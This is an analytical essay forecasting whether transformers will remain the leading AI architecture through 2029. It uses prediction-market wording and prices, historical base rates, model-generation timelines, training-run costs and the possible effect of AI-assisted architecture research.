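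Definitions matter more as hybrids improve. If a model like Kimi K3 took the lead, it would count as a success for transformers in the market on dominance, because hybrids with transformer components don't count as a loss there. The same model might count as a breakthrough in the market on a significant new architecture, where "a significant fusion of a transformer with other components" qualifies. Carlini's rules class state-space models as new architectures but don't mention hybrids.

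The question about the best multimodal model of 2027 has the broadest rules, which allow linear attention, recurrent connections and almost any other layer alongside self-attention. But they also require positional encoding, which K3's softmax layers lack, so a literal reading could exclude a model that the question's author clearly meant to include.

Traders have already disagreed over such wording. In Manifold's market on a significant new architecture, an account marked as a bot put the chance at 75% because it thought Mamba-3 already met all the criteria. Another trader told it to reread them. The objection seems right, since the rules require a model that roughly matches the best transformers at most tasks, and Mamba-3 is a layer design tested in much smaller models. In August 2025, when the market was titled *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, three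 traders put the chance at 46%.

Rules on missing evidence can lower a market's price even if traders expect transformers to last. ThanhDo's market resolves No if nobody can establish the parameter count. A trader who is 90% sure that the leader will be a transformer-based LLM, but sees only a 55% chance that the published evidence will be enough, should price Yes at about 50% (0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495). The multimodal market doesn't have this problem because it stays open until someone discloses the architecture. The AGI market falls back on the developer's own description.

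Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* separates the possibilities better than a yes-or-no question can. In May 2026, its nine traders gave these chances for the route to AGI:

- 7% for transformers without further breakthroughs
- 50% for breakthroughs that build on transformers
- 5% for another kind of large model, such as Mamba or a diffusion model
- 38% for a new paradigm, such as JEPA

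Transformers stay central in the first two cases, which add up to 57%. The figure these views imply is probably higher, because JEPA models and most diffusion language models are also made of transformers. The small share for Mamba also suggests that these traders expect either continuity or a much deeper change than replacing one token mixer with another.

### How often architectures change

Frankle's remark about generations allows a rough calculation. The LSTM appeared in 1997 and the transformer in 2017. If a new dominant design arrives every 20 years on average, at a constant rate, the chance that none arrives in the 3.1 years to the end of 2029 is

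e^(−3.1/20) ≈ 0.86

Another method uses only the transformer's age and assumes that today is a random moment in its period of leadership. A design that has led for T years then has a T/(T + t) chance of leading for at least t more. The transformer has led for 9.5 years, so its chance of leading for at least another 3.1 years is 9.5/12.6, or about 75%.

Both figures are imprecise because the first is based on a single interval and the second on none. They also cover only a complete replacement of the transformer, not the gradual spread of linear layers, which could change the answer under the layer count.

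The prices on Carlini's question imply a lower chance. Traders gave 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030. If a displaced transformer never regains the lead, these prices imply a 65% chance (52/80) that a transformer leading in January 2027 would still lead in January 2030. Transformers now look almost certain to lead in January 2027, so traders with the same view of the later years would now price 2030 at about 65%. However, only four people set these prices, and some may have doubted that a heavily modified transformer would count as a "slight modification".

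### How many model generations remain

A new architecture usually needs a new large training run, so the number of runs before 2030 limits how many chances it gets. Version numbers give a rough sense of how often these runs happen, though a company can also raise them after further training of an old model.

| Developer | Last two generations | Months between them | More by the end of 2029 at this pace |
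|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 and GPT-6 | 13 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 | 11 | 3 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 | 12 | 3 |

OpenAI's earlier generations took longer. The average gap from GPT-3 to GPT-6 was 25 months, which would leave time for only one more generation. One to three generations per developer is therefore a reasonable estimate. At the faster pace, three leading companies would make nine decisions about architecture in total, but a switch away from transformers would change the answer only if the company that made it led at the end of 2029.

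Developers must also choose the architecture before training begins. If a model takes a year to release after that choice, a new design has to be proven by the end of 2028. Moonshot was quicker, releasing K3 nine months after it published the smaller Kimi Linear. A company could also decide much later by converting a finished transformer, as DeepSeek did with sparse attention.

### The cost of a failed training run

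Rush expected to lose mainly because large developers can't afford to gamble. A trader on Manifold's question about 2026 made the same argument, and the sums have grown since. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* projects that on current trends the clusters used to train leading models will cost over $100 billion by 2030. If such a cluster lasts four years, a three-month run uses up about $6 billion of its value. A company that had to repeat a failed run could also fall most of a generation behind, since there is about one generation a year.

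Money already committed may also give the transformer an advantage. Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough* describes the large companies as betting nearly all their research and capital spending on pre-trained transformers. But much of that spending would still be useful if the architecture changed, because the same data centres and GPUs can run linear attention.

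Better training methods could also keep the transformer ahead, because a challenger would have to outperform an improving transformer. One Manifold trader sold a No position on the Frankle–Rush wager, expecting researchers to turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning.

However, a smaller run loses less money if it fails. Epoch AI expects clusters in 2030 to support training runs of about 10²⁹ operations. A run a thousandth of that size would cost about $210 million on GPUs that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and cost $3 an hour. That is still a large loss, but it is much smaller than $6 billion, so a developer could more easily justify trying a new architecture at that scale.

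Developers can also limit the risk by testing a design in steps. Moonshot tried its linear layers in a model with 48 billion parameters before using them in one with 2.8 trillion. Smaller tests can miss problems, though, and the weakness in MiniMax's first hybrid became clear only at a larger scale. Still, K3 is a counterexample to Rush's expectation that developers of very large models would refuse major changes.

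### AI systems as architecture researchers

AI systems that do research could speed up the search for a successor to the transformer. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the transformer's inventors, says in Unsupervised Learning's *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are* that coding agents have made his own research ten times as productive. This is one person's estimate of the gain in carrying out research, and the quality of the ideas may not have improved as well.

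Faster research would also produce more ideas to test, and most of them would probably fail. Of the 19 transformer modifications that Zhao and colleagues tested, only one gave a reliable gain and also trained successfully at 3 billion parameters. If AI systems proposed 1,900 modifications of the same quality, about 100 would meet both conditions, and someone would still have to find out which work in a model a thousand times larger.

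Automated researchers would have to compete with training new models and serving paying customers for the chips those larger tests need. Epoch AI saw no particular reason to expect faster algorithmic progress, though it may have given too little weight to research by AI systems. It also thought faster progress would probably encourage developers to use more compute, not less.

If AI tripled the pace of architecture research, the 3.1 years to the end of 2029 would count as 9.3 in the historical estimates. The transformer's chance of keeping its lead would then fall from 86% to 63% by the first method and from 75% to 51% by the second. The tripling is only an assumption, and AI researchers would probably spend much of their effort on improving transformers, since a company can use those improvements without starting again.
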